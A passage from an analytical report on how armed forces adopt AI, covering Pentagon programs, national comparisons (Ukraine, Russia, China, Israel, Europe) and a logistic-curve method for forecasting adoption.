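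Steckler's evidence on careers strongly supports the theory. Soldiers who took part in the Army's AI scholar program had worse promotion prospects than the Army as a whole. Army drone operators are enlisted soldiers who earn less than helicopter pilots and still do the menial chores that come with their rank. The Army has created new AI and robotics career paths, but it doesn't plan to assign its robotics technicians below brigade level, which would keep them out of the small units that would use most of the drones.

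Steckler's list can't show which barrier matters most, because he doesn't measure how much delay each one causes and the categories overlap enough that he uses Replicator as an example of four of them. Having served in a failed program, he is well placed to see its faults but may give them more weight than an outsider would. He acknowledges that software is easier to build and distribute than drones, so the industrial barriers apply less to a tool like GenAI.mil.

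### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth tried to remove many of these obstacles by order. His AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) calls for an "AI-first" force and treats slow adoption as a greater risk than imperfect AI. It set up the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive non-statutory requirements, and also deals with security approvals. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth calling such barriers now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

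Hegseth also wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. So far, the Pentagon can evidently add new models from a supplier it already uses much faster than it can admit a new supplier. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the public and to the Pentagon on the same day in May 2026. ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil on August 31 "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The "long-anticipated" addition of Elon Musk's Grok came the same day (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

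Seven "pace-setting projects" were supposed to show what the new approach could do:

- Swarm Forge brings combat units and technology companies together to try new ways of fighting with AI.
- Agent Network develops AI agents for planning and managing battles.
- Ender's Foundry builds AI-enabled simulations.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours.
- Project Grant concerns deterrence.
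- GenAI.mil gives staff access to commercial models.
- Enterprise Agents develops AI agents for office work.

Each project had to show its work to a user within six months. By May, GenAI.mil was in service, while Swarm Forge was still inviting proposals from companies, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). GenAI.mil had opened a month before Hegseth issued the strategy, so its success is weak evidence about whether the strategy works. Kane and Chaudhry reported that the Pentagon missed the July deadline for first demonstrations.

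The strategy is strongest on approvals and access to data. Officials who refuse the AI office's requests for data must justify the refusal within seven days. The strategy does less to change careers or doctrine, though each service chief had to appoint someone to develop AI alongside new ways of fighting. Hegseth also told officials to base future funding mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects missions. Use is much easier to measure than effect, so program managers have a reason to pursue sign-ups.

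Responsibility for AI has also shifted within the Pentagon. Its first central AI office, founded in 2018, reported to the chief information officer. That office's successor reported to the deputy defense secretary until an August 2025 memo moved it under the research and engineering chief. Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion" and quotes the first office's former director, Jack Shanahan, who thought it signaled to the force that AI was not a priority. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, told Federal News Network that the move had helped it work faster. GenAI.mil's launch four months after the memo gives his claim some support, although one project is weak evidence. Newsroom America reported that the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026.

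The Pentagon also lost about 8 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025, and Steckler warns that the remaining staff have more work and less institutional knowledge. The cuts fell heavily on the testing office, and the office for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The losses didn't stop GenAI.mil from opening in December 2025. They may matter more for projects that need experienced engineers and contracting officers, but no one has shown that they caused the missed deadline.

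Hegseth's plan for drones goes further than the January strategy. On September 30 he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that planners want the command to begin operating by October 2027. They set a deadline of December 4, 2026, for telling the services which robotics career fields to create. Congress has to authorize a new command of this kind.

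### Do uses that leave roles intact spread first?

The successes mostly fit the prediction. GenAI.mil and Maven spread to many people who kept the same jobs, ranks and units. Under Hegseth's strategy, an AI-first force must redesign its workflows as if AI had existed from the start, not just add AI to existing ones. There is far less public evidence of redesigned workflows than of new user accounts.

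The prediction explains the failures less well. The Apache–Shadow pairing protected the pilots' role, but crews stopped using it because the drone didn't suit their missions. Maven's targeting tools are well ahead of its logistics tools, though neither threatens anyone powerful. LUCAS and Replicator both supplied expendable drones, but LUCAS reached combat quickly while Replicator fell short. Keeping roles intact removes one reason to resist a technology, but the technology still has to work, reach units in useful numbers and connect to the systems around it.

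The technologies that were adopted quickly also had other advantages. GenAI.mil and Maven are software, which costs little to copy, and LUCAS followed a design that had already worked in war. A fairer test would compare technologies that are equally cheap and mature but affect careers differently. The Navy's choice of an unmanned tanker over an armed carrier drone comes closer to that test, but it could have other explanations. Autonomous Warfare Command could provide another test, because it would give people who specialize in unmanned systems a four-star commander and a career path of their own, neither of which Army drone operators have today.

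## Why do other armed forces adopt AI at different rates?

Comparing armed forces across countries tests adoption-capacity theory more widely than comparing American programs does, but it makes other causes harder to rule out. Any military can be compared on five factors: how much money it has, how broad its critical task is, how much it experiments, how long ago it went through a change of regime or lost a war, and how much threat it faces. The first four come from Horowitz's theory, and threat is the main rival explanation.

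*The Very Long Game*, a 2024 book of 25 country studies, found that in late 2023 and early 2024 most of these countries wanted AI to improve what their armed forces already did. They used it mainly with drones and for surveillance, and almost half used it for maintenance and logistics. Few projects had become regular programs with their own budget lines. According to Science|Business, the book also found that authoritarian governments face many of the same obstacles as democracies, and that countries with highly digital public services aren't quicker to adopt military AI.

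### Ukraine

Ukraine had reasons to change how it acquired weapons long before 2022. In 2014 a revolution replaced its government, Russia seized Crimea, and a war began in the eastern Donbas region that continued for the next eight years. Yet almost all of Ukraine's conventional weapons still came from Ukroboronprom, a state conglomerate of Soviet-era enterprises. Between 2014 and 2020 the acquisition system met only 13 percent of the General Staff's requests for new or upgraded equipment, according to *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. About a fifth of the research projects under way in 2020 had been running for 20 years or more.

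After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's government shortened every stage between identifying a need and delivering a weapon. CSIS based this assessment on interviews with officials, soldiers and companies, and on its researcher's experience as a government adviser.

| Stage | Before the invasion | After the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | 3 to 6 months | Weeks to a few months |
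| Design and prototype | 3 to 20 years | A few weeks to 6 months |
| Approval for service | 1 to 2 years | Up to 3 months, often 2 weeks for uncrewed systems |
| Contract | 6 months to 1 year | 1 to 6 months |
| Manufacture and delivery | 2 to 5 years | 3 months to 1 year |

Ukrainian officials call the approval stage "adoption into service", but it only gives the armed forces permission to buy and use a system. Before the invasion, a new weapon had to pass factory tests and state trials, receive a NATO stock number, and then get approval for operation. In wartime, a manufacturer can go through simplified tests, submit five documents and apply directly for approval for operation. For drones and jamming equipment, one directorate of the General Staff both runs the tests and issues the approval. These approvals are valid only during the war, and officials expect the full procedure to return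 afterwards.

The table probably exaggerates the change, because small drones make up much more of what Ukraine buys now than they did before 2022. But Ukraine has also developed larger weapons faster. The Palyanitsa cruise missile, for example, went from concept to prototype in a year and a half.

Ukraine mostly bypassed its old purchasing system instead of reforming it. At first the armed forces couldn't officially buy a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies through a live video feed, because their equipment lists had no name for it. So volunteers raised money and supplied the drones. In 2023 the government created a separate budget for uncrewed systems, with simpler rules, and put the state communications service in charge of it.

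CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* estimates that this kind of spending reached 165 billion hryvnias in 2025, nearly a third of what Ukraine spent on weapons. CSIS's other report puts drones at 6.7 percent of that year's acquisition budget. The figures are hard to reconcile, partly because much of the budget is secret.

Almost 700 Ukrainian units can now buy equipment themselves from a list approved by the defense ministry. Some of their money comes directly from the state and some from local governments, which gave units 16 billion hryvnias in 2023. Since August 2025, units have also earned points for enemy hits confirmed in Delta, the country's decision-support system, and spent them in an online store, Brave1 Market. The first unit to order with points received its drones six days later, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Brave1 Market*. In less than a year, more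 than 400 combat units used points to order over 500,000 drones (Ukraine’s Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*).

The points quickly show manufacturers what soldiers want. They also favor units whose results are easy to confirm, so a unit that strikes often may get new equipment before one that mostly does reconnaissance. A force that buys from hundreds of firms also has to train people on many different models and keep those models repaired and supplied.

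Soldiers also influence the designs directly. Operators tell engineers what has stopped working, and engineers sometimes go to the front to fix it. People with combat experience sit on the commissions that evaluate new drones. CSIS cites Royal United Services Institute researchers who found that turning a need at the front into a mass-produced FPV drone could take two months.

The defense analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Steckler that Ukraine's top leaders were initially skeptical of FPV drones, and later of fiber-optic ones, because they thought the drones were too low-tech. Fiber-optic drones trail a thin cable so that jamming can't cut the link to the pilot. Russia gained an early advantage before demand from the front overrode these doubts. Letting units make their own purchases makes such resistance less effective, because a skeptical general no longer controls every purchase.

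Besides buying drones, Ukraine has since reorganized its armed forces around them. In 2024 it decided to create a separate branch for uncrewed systems. Its Drone Line project brought together some of the best drone units to create a "kill zone" 10 to 15 kilometers deep, in which drones would stop all enemy activity, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research center. Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, writes that drone units make up 20 percent of Ukraine's personnel but cause more than 80 percent of enemy casualties. He is a former Ukrainian defense minister and argues that these changes amount to a revolution in warfare, so he isn't a neutral observer. Most of the drones still need pilots, so Ukraine is a better example of adopting drones than AI.

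The timing of Ukraine's change supports the explanation based on threat. Its armed forces changed slowly from 2014 to 2022, even though a recent revolution and loss of territory should have made them flexible under Horowitz's theory. They changed much faster once Russia threatened the whole country, though foreign aid and cheap commercial parts also helped. Still, Ukraine had to build a second purchasing system beside the first, which suggests that the old organization remained as hard to change as Horowitz would expect.

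### Russia

Russia's and Ukraine's armed forces are useful to compare because both grew out of the Soviet military. They have since diverged in how they organize themselves and bring in commercial technology, as CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine’s Military Is Going Digital* points out.

Before 2022, Russia built its drone doctrine around the Orlan, a reconnaissance aircraft that could fly farther and longer than the Chinese quadcopters common in Ukraine. Orlan operators answered only to high command and artillery officers, according to *How drones change everything and nothing* (2025), from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza. Ukrainian operators could use their quadcopters to support troops at the front, and so could the Russian-backed militias in the Donbas, which had existed only since 2014. This fits Horowitz's theory well, since the militias were younger than Russia's regular forces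 and used drones more flexibly. But the militias also had different equipment and were already at war, which could also explain the difference.

Russia caught up by copying designs and producing them in quantity. Iran developed the Shahed long-range attack drone, which Russia began using in late 2022. Russia then improved the drone's navigation and targeting and mass-produced it. Zagorodnyuk reports that by early 2026 Russia was launching almost a thousand drones on some nights. Russia has also been especially active with fiber-optic drones.

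Russian forces also learned to coordinate their use of small drones. By the winter and spring of 2025 they were systematically attacking supply routes along the whole front, according to Ukrainian soldiers and analysts cited by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2025) credits a new state center called Rubicon with reforming Russian drone development and production, although StrategyPage is a weaker source than the others.

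Russia has had trouble getting some of the technology it needs. Steckler writes that sanctions slowed its early efforts to keep up, and that it has obtained Nvidia processors for its drones through gray-market suppliers. It also used Starlink, an American commercial satellite network, to control long-range drones until Ukraine restricted this in February 2026.

Central control seems to have made Russia slow to find new uses for drones but good at spreading them once it had chosen a design. Ukraine's looser system has the opposite strengths. The threshold rule combines these abilities into a single measure of organizational capital, C, so it can't represent a military that is poor at one and good at the other.

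### China

China has much more money than Russia or Ukraine, a leading AI industry and a clear rival in the United States. AI also suits how China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) thinks about war. In its doctrine, the PLA treats information as the decisive element and aims to paralyze an enemy by striking its sensors, communications and command systems. Software that helps find weak points in those systems is therefore a sustaining use for the PLA.

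In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analyzed more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related goods and services that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to identify the documents, had the model translate them, and then read a large number themselves. The PLA wanted tools to detect American ships and submarines, predict social unrest from news and social media, and generate fake videos. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

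Most of these projects had relatively small budgets, and many had deadlines of only three to six months. This suggests that the PLA is trying many ideas and expects some to fail. But many of the requests required bidders to have been in business for at least three years. Most of Ukraine's 500 or so defense companies were founded after the invasion, and under such a rule, a Ukrainian drone company founded in 2023 would have had to wait until 2026 to bid.

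Chinese leaders don't fully trust PLA officers' judgment, and Probasco and her colleagues think the leaders may want decision-support systems to make up for its shortcomings. The same distrust could make the systems less useful. Bresnick argues in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that centralized decision-making may keep the PLA from getting their full benefit. Giving a brigade commander a recommendation in seconds saves little time if the commander then has to wait for permission to act on it.

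CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* describes other difficulties, drawing on 59 journal articles published between 2020 and 2022 by PLA officers and researchers, defense engineers and academics. Many of these writers feared that the PLA was behind the US military in developing and fielding AI. Several doubted that it could build trustworthy systems, secure its networks or keep communications working in a major war. According to CSET's summary of the study, they also thought that the PLA needed better sensors and data collection and management, and stronger standards and testing.

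Lack of combat experience makes the data and testing problems worse. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so it has no recent combat records for training software and few officers who have seen plans fail under fire. Exercises can fill some of the gap, but Chinese contractors still have to rely on tests that some Chinese specialists consider inadequate, whereas a Ukrainian engineer can learn from operators at the front whether a change to a drone works. Heiko Borchert, co-editor of *The Very Long Game*, also asked in Science|Business how well a system trained only on Chinese data would work against anything else.

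Bresnick worked on both CSET studies, and the newer one describes a more active PLA. The journal articles date from 2022 or earlier, whereas by 2024 the PLA was asking suppliers to install models from DeepSeek, a company founded in 2023. The sources also have different biases. Specialists who want money for testing have a reason to emphasize weaknesses, and a purchasing request shows only what someone wanted to buy. Probasco and colleagues couldn't tell which projects produced working systems or whether units adopted them.

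Both the older and the newer evidence show that chips are a weakness for China. Bresnick wrote that China still depended on foreign semiconductors for high-end AI, and the procurement records include requests for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. China can't remove this obstacle with money alone while the United States restricts exports.

### Israel

Israel developed much of its targeting software inside its intelligence services. Conscription helps because it lets the military choose from each year's school-leavers and send many of the best programmers and mathematicians to technical units such as Unit 8200, which handles signals intelligence. There they work close to the analysts who need their tools. Many later join technology companies and return to the military as reservists, so knowledge moves between the two.

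Frequent operations in Gaza and Lebanon have given these units recent data and users with urgent needs. Aviv Kochavi, Israel's chief of staff until January 2023, said that the military had once identified about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while a new system could produce 100 a day. That is a 730-fold increase if the system runs every day. His figures don't show how many of the targets were correct.

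Targeting software also suited the Israeli military, which had long relied on intelligence to guide air strikes. The software made that process faster without threatening the roles of pilots or intelligence officers. Adamsky's account suggests that this practical approach is older than AI, since Israel used new methods of precision warfare in the 1980s before it had a theory of them. The approach also has drawbacks, as Israel's defense AI work is poorly coordinated and doesn't make full use of the country's technology industry.

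Israel's military is quite old by Horowitz's measure, because the state has not changed its regime or clearly lost a major war since its founding in 1948. But conscription replaces much of the military's workforce every few years, which may offset some of the effects of age.

### Europe and smaller states

European countries together spend a great deal on defense, but each has its own budget, suppliers and secrecy rules. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom all believe they should be able to produce military AI themselves. The Dutch government allows only its own research organization, TNO, to develop algorithms closely tied to how its forces plan and carry out certain operations. Such rules protect sensitive knowledge but make it harder for neighboring countries to share the cost of development.

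Many governments acquire AI when they buy other equipment, such as F-35 fighters or advanced air defense systems, that comes with software from the United States or Israel. In 2023 an Israeli official said his country would put its air defense algorithms inside Finland's command system. This is a quick way to get AI, but the buyer may not know exactly how the software works or be able to change it. Foreign products can also take money and attention away from domestic ones. Smaller countries sometimes sell military software too. Denmark's SitaWare, a command-and-control program, is used in Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

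NATO took a similar shortcut in March 2025, when it bought a version of Maven Smart System from Palantir for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. NATO said it took six months to go from setting out the requirement to acquiring the system, which is very fast for an alliance of 32 countries. But the software went to NATO's own command, not to each member's army. Its value will depend on how much data the members agree to share and whether headquarters staff change how they work.

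Horowitz saw labor shortages as a motive for adopting AI in Australia and Canada. They also affect South Korea, where the population is aging and the armed forces are shrinking. South Korea has chosen a unit in each service to try out AI, and civilian ministries help pay for development. Estonia, Singapore and Taiwan also see AI and uncrewed systems as a way to free up scarce personnel. A machine that fills an empty post should meet less resistance than one that takes somebody's job. Zagorodnyuk notes that a shortage of infantry also pushed Ukraine to use more uncrewed systems.

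Since 2022, the threat from Russia has made European governments more interested in cheap drones. In September 2025, nineteen Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and stopping them cost far more than the drones were worth. Britain's defense review that year called for large numbers of uncrewed systems alongside a smaller number of expensive ones. But in March 2026, Armin Papperger publicly dismissed Ukraine's drone innovations. He heads Rheinmetall, a German arms company that sells the kind of expensive equipment that cheap drones might displace.

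There are also better reasons for caution. *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* (Fried, 2025) draws lessons from Ukraine for France and questions whether aerial drones will remain decisive as defenses against them improve. A country at peace can wait and see, and may avoid stockpiling drones that soon become outdated. But if it waits, it will also have fewer people who know how to use the next generation.

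### The lack of comparable data

No public dataset seems to measure how deeply different armed forces have adopted AI. The country studies in *The Very Long Game* come closest. They draw on public sources and interviews to cover the same topics for each country: how its military thinks about AI, develops it, organizes for it, pays for it, uses it and trains people to work with it.

In early 2024, all 25 countries studied favored AI that learns from large amounts of data and works under human control. Training was limited and mostly aimed to teach soldiers to understand and handle AI properly. The country studies found no military that had used AI to change warfare fundamentally.

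Data on countries' military AI projects and spending are of limited use for testing theories of adoption. Sometimes a single project was enough to count a country as pursuing a particular use of AI, so a small trial could look the same as a large program. Reported annual spending ranged from a few hundred thousand euros or dollars to almost $5 billion in the United States, but countries define AI spending differently and some don't publish it. Researchers can't use these figures to calculate how much an extra billion dollars or a more flexible organization speeds up adoption.

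### The five points compared

The table's ratings are judgments based on the evidence above. Age is the number of years to 2026 on Horowitz's measure.

| Military | Money | Critical task | Experimentation | Age | Threat | Adoption so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Small economy, but 34 percent of it went to defense in 2024 | Broadened under pressure from the front | Very high, among both units and companies | 12, or 35 without the 2014 revolution | Existential | Slow until 2022, then very fast for drones |
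| Russia | Large budget, but sanctions limit parts | Narrow at first, with drones serving commanders and artillery | Low at first, now led by the state | 35 | High during a long war | Slow start, then rapid growth |
| China | Very large | Already centered on information, which suits AI | Many small projects | 77 | Serious, but no current war | Unclear |
| Israel | Moderate, with American aid | Intelligence-led strikes, which suit targeting software | High, especially in technical units | 78 | Severe and frequent | Fast for targeting |
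| European NATO members | Large in total but divided | Often built around expensive equipment and allied operations | Many trials, few regular programs | Varies widely | Rising since 2022 | Uneven, often through foreign purchases |

A military's age is a poor predictor of how quickly it adopts AI. Israel's and China's militaries differ in age by only a year, yet Israel has used AI extensively in war while China's progress is uncertain. Russia's military is less than half as old as Israel's, but it was slow to let front-line units control drones. Ukraine's, the youngest of the five, adopted drones quickly only after 2022.

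How well AI fits a military's critical task is a better explanation, at least for Israel. It also helps explain why the Russian army accepted drones that spotted for artillery before it made wide use of other drones. But the evidence is limited because few researchers have studied how these militaries define their jobs, and China's case shows that a good fit in theory doesn't prove that units use the technology well.

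Threat explains why Ukraine sped up its adoption of AI, but it doesn't fully explain why other countries adopt at different rates. Taiwan faces a powerful enemy and has one of the world's most advanced electronics industries, but its civilian and defense companies work largely apart, so its armed forces miss out on much of the country's talent. South Korea has a similar split, partly because technology companies find defense work unattractive. Estonia is a leader in digital government and borders Russia, but its military is conservative and concentrates on immediate needs. All three countries face an obvious danger, but none is fighting a war that would show which equipment and procedures don't work.

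Threatened countries may also copy projects that don't suit their needs. Taiwan modeled an AI pilot project on AlphaDogfight, an American contest in which algorithms flew simulated fighter jets against each other. The project was ambitious but poorly thought out, and the contest, designed for American research needs, was an odd starting point for Taiwan's air force.

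## How can the spread of military AI be forecast?

An analyst can turn adoption-capacity theory into a forecast in five steps: choose one use of AI, estimate what it requires, score each military's capacity, account for its incentive to adopt, and forecast access, routine use and reorganized practice separately. Most of these steps rely on judgment, and writing each judgment down lets others challenge it and makes it easier to correct when new evidence arrives.

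### From theory to procedure

A forecast should cover a single use of military AI because different uses make different demands on adopters. It must also specify the possible adopters, such as the world's armed forces or the battalions of one army, and what counts as adoption. Any list of uses will always be incomplete, because even experts can fail to foresee some. In 1904 B.A. Fiske, an American naval officer who did more than almost anyone to electrify the navy, wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

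The analyst should first estimate how much money, organizational change, usable data and connection to other systems a military use of AI requires. The analyst should then score the organization's capacity to adopt it from evidence other than success with that use, such as how long the organization took to change something unrelated. For example, the US Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013, tried it out in 2017, made it official in 2022 and replaced it with a revised version in June 2025. Steckler uses this twelve-year effort to show how slowly the Army changes. A fitness test needs no scarce chips or new factories, so most of the delay came from the organization, although Congress also intervened.

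Waiting times are another independent measure. Kane and Chaudhry report that a Pentagon authorization to run software on a government network can take 12 to 18 months, and that an engineer's security clearance can take most of a year. An analyst can collect such figures before anyone knows whether an AI project will succeed.

Research on civilian employers also suggests that earlier investments help predict AI adoption. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026), a study of remote work and generative AI, found that digital infrastructure and implementation skills made firms more likely to adopt AI where it suited their work. It measured adoption by mentions of AI in job advertisements, which miss informal use by existing staff. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that early AI use in European workplaces depended more on whether the workforce was digitally integrated and had institutional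 support than on national productivity. Military forecasters could similarly check how many units already work from shared digital records, as well as the size of the defense budget.

Forecasters should score a country's incentive to adopt military AI separately from its capacity to do so. Incentive depends on the threats the country faces, any shortage of recruits, and what its leaders want. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz suggests that democracies may value AI because it puts fewer soldiers at risk, while autocracies may value it because they distrust their own people. Forecasters shouldn't simply add the two scores, because a military with no interest in a particular use of AI won't adopt it, however capable it is.

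A forecast needs separate estimates for three stages of adoption. Access means people can use the tool. Routine use means they rely on it in ordinary work, and reorganized practice means the military has changed its jobs, training or units to suit it. The official counts for GenAI.mil cover access and use but not reorganization.

Even detailed usage records don't show whether AI has changed how an organization works. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) classified companies' ChatGPT messages by content. The classification showed which tasks people used ChatGPT for, but not whether their productivity or their organization's routines changed. The paper concludes that firms are still learning where to use AI in their work.

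### A worked example

The logistic curve is a simple way to express a forecast:

share adopted = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here t is the number of years since the start, t0 is the year in which half of the possible adopters have adopted, k is the speed of spread, and e is about 2.718. The model in which holdouts learn from adopters produces the same S-curve, with r in place of k. Going from 10 to 90 percent adoption takes about 4.4 years if k is 1, and twice as long if k is 0.5.

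In this example with invented numbers, an analyst forecasts how two uses of AI will spread within one military. A staff assistant is cheap and leaves jobs intact, so the analyst chooses a growth rate of k = 1 and a midpoint of t0 = 3 years. Its adoption share by year 5 is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 88 percent. One kind of autonomous drone needs new formations, so the analyst chooses k = 0.5 and t0 = 8. Its adoption share by year 5 is 1 / (1 + e^(1.5)), or about 18 percent.

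These results depend heavily on the midpoint, t0. The table shows the share adopted by year 5 if t0 moves by two years and k stays fixed.

| Use | Midpoint two years earlier | Original midpoint | Midpoint two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant (k = 1) | 98% | 88% | 50% |
| New formations (k = 0.5) | 38% | 18% | 8% |

Few analysts could estimate the midpoint of a new military technology's spread to within two years, so a forecast should give a range. Past cases offer a starting point. The US Navy took about 15 years to integrate radio. Submarines spread a little faster. The first modern one entered American service in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets. Ding and Dafoe note some evidence that new general-purpose technologies now raise productivity sooner than earlier ones did, which would justify an earlier midpoint for AI. The analyst can then adjust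 the estimate for capacity and incentive, but no established formula converts scores for these factors into years.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why fitting a curve to the first year or two of user counts usually fails to predict later adoption. Early data contain a lot of information about the initial growth rate but very little about when growth will slow or where it will stop. Fitted curves tend to place the midpoint close to the present and the final level at about twice the current one. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, also warns that such fits often underestimate the final level.

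The first adopters may also differ from everyone else. In one of Sandberg and colleagues' simulations, a contagion spreads through a population split into two groups, one with 10 percent of people and the other with 90 percent. Two versions with different levels of immunity and incubation times produce the same curve for 18 days and then diverge sharply. Similarly, enthusiasts in the military who sign up for a language model in its first month may reveal little about officers who have avoided it.

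Adoption is easier to forecast when its upper limit is known. For access to GenAI.mil, that limit is roughly the three million people who are eligible. Nobody knows what share of offices will eventually reorganize around the software, and a curve fitted to sign-ups can't predict it.

### What can break the curve

The formula assumes that every possible adopter eventually adopts and that conditions stay the same. If an analyst expects only 60% to adopt, for example, they can multiply the result by 0.6, but some changes in conditions would require a new forecast.

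A major war could bring the midpoint forward by years. Steckler expects a total war with a country such as China to remove political obstacles first and speed up the bureaucracy, while cultural resistance within the military would weaken after early setbacks. Shortages of batteries, rare earth minerals and older types of chip would remain. Forces would also still need time to train. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, but the first arrived 15 months later, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently.

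Wars also affect the spread of military AI to countries that aren't fighting in them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as a learning community that trades battlefield lessons and develops systems together. A supplier's decision to export can similarly speed up access, as when NATO acquired its version of Maven in six months, but it does much less to speed up changes in how militaries organize and work.

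A shocking accident could lower the ceiling on adoption if commanders banned a use or operators stopped trusting the technology, but much would depend on what people blamed. An American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people in 2026, but Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error. Maven's user numbers still doubled between January and September.

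Political decisions can change access even faster. In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, the president ordered the Pentagon to deploy new models within a month and to end contracts with companies that restrict how it uses their technology. A later president could reverse either order. A political dispute had already led the Pentagon to replace Claude, even though the system worked and units wanted to keep it.

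A new generation of models changes what organizations can adopt. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a framework for companies, therefore uses three overlapping S-curves: one for older machine learning, one for generative AI and agents, and one for more autonomous systems. Each wave starts before organizations have finished absorbing the previous one. A military staff that has fully adopted a drafting assistant may still be at the bottom of the curve for agents that do the work themselves.

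### Does rapid AI progress speed up adoption?

Kane and Chaudhry identify five shortages that limit how much AI the Pentagon can absorb: skilled staff, computing power, usable data, evaluation, and authority to operate (the security approval for running software on a network). Capable software agents could relieve some of them. An agent could write the code that connects an old database to a new program, convert inconsistent maintenance records into one format, or label images for a person to check. A military that can't hire enough engineers might need fewer of them. Under the threshold rule, better AI would lower the requirements for a use.

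There is some evidence for this. Pentagon staff have already used AI to do most of the work of modernizing old code. Adding Claude to Maven also made the existing software more productive. Steckler cites an official who said that image recognition had raised the number of targets the system could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that Claude raised it to 5,000 by streamlining operators' work. These figures measure speed, not accuracy. Among civilian firms, *Organizational Technology Ladders* reports that the link between remote work and later AI adoption was much stronger in those that seemed to have trouble coordinating remote staff, which suggests that some organizations use AI to make up for a weakness.

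The case against starts with slow approvals. If a leading model appears every four months and a network authorization takes 15 months, three newer models will have appeared by the time the first is approved. The delay mainly affects new suppliers and new systems. Congress has told the military services to accept one another's security reviews, but in a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, none reported getting an authorization in under six months.

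Agents also can't remove several other limits. They need more computing power, and Kane and Chaudhry report that Pentagon-owned facilities take 6 to 18 months to accredit, or more than two years if they are classified or complex. Many contracts don't give the Pentagon the right to train AI on data from its own operations, so it would have to renegotiate them. An agent can draft a test, but someone accountable still has to decide whether the results are good enough. Steckler adds that agents are still inaccurate and inconsistent, and that researchers expect this to continue in high-stakes work for the foreseeable future. That forecast may soon be outdated because the models are improving quickly.

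Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that much of the department's data was still stored in aging systems that modern software couldn't easily reach, MeriTalk reported. AI agents should be able to help with this problem if someone gives them access. Stanley also named policy as an obstacle.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that rapid AI progress is speeding up militaries' access to AI much more than changes in how they work. The Pentagon is adopting AI faster than it did two years ago, but the models are improving faster still, so the gap between what AI can do and what the Pentagon can absorb is probably growing. Agents should bring the midpoint forward most for uses held back by messy data and old software. They should matter less where the main obstacles are careers, command authority or trust.

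### Consequences for the balance of power

Adoption-capacity theory predicts that a lasting lead comes from the uses of AI that require reorganization. If so, the leader in AI research may not gain that lead. In an interview in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz worried that American companies would make the breakthroughs while their government lagged in using them, and that China might get the technology later but adopt its benefits faster.

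Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that shortages push America's adversaries toward choices that produce more lethal forces than well-funded Western procurement does. If so, a forecast that relies on spending will place those countries' adoption midpoints too late.

Governments will also find it hard to tell who is ahead. They can count a rival's ships, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that AI is difficult to count and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong, so governments are likely to disagree about its effect on the balance of power. In the worked example, 88 percent of the military's offices adopt the staff assistant, but only 18 percent of its combat units adopt the autonomous drones. A foreign observer who saw the military buy both might assume that it had adopted both.

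Horowitz expects this uncertainty to encourage racing whether AI spreads quickly or slowly. If it spreads slowly, governments fear that a rival will gain a lead they can't copy, and if it spreads quickly, they feel they must hurry to keep up. Either way, they tend to assume the worst about what they can't see. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* finds strong evidence that smaller wars speed up the spread of military AI, but considers it contested whether the resulting arms race makes a war between great powers more likely.

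### Allies at different speeds

Stanley said that America's allies "are behind" because they lack its resources, experience and scale. His department is advising some of them on which of its expensive mistakes to avoid. Such advice can spare late adopters some failed experiments, but they still have to reorganize their own forces.

Differences in speed matter most when allies fight together. Suppose one headquarters can prepare a plan in ten minutes, but an ally that must approve the plan takes six hours to check it against its own records. The faster ally can wait six hours, act alone, or persuade the slower ally to use the faster one's software. Acting alone weakens the alliance, and sharing software can make the slower ally dependent on the faster one.

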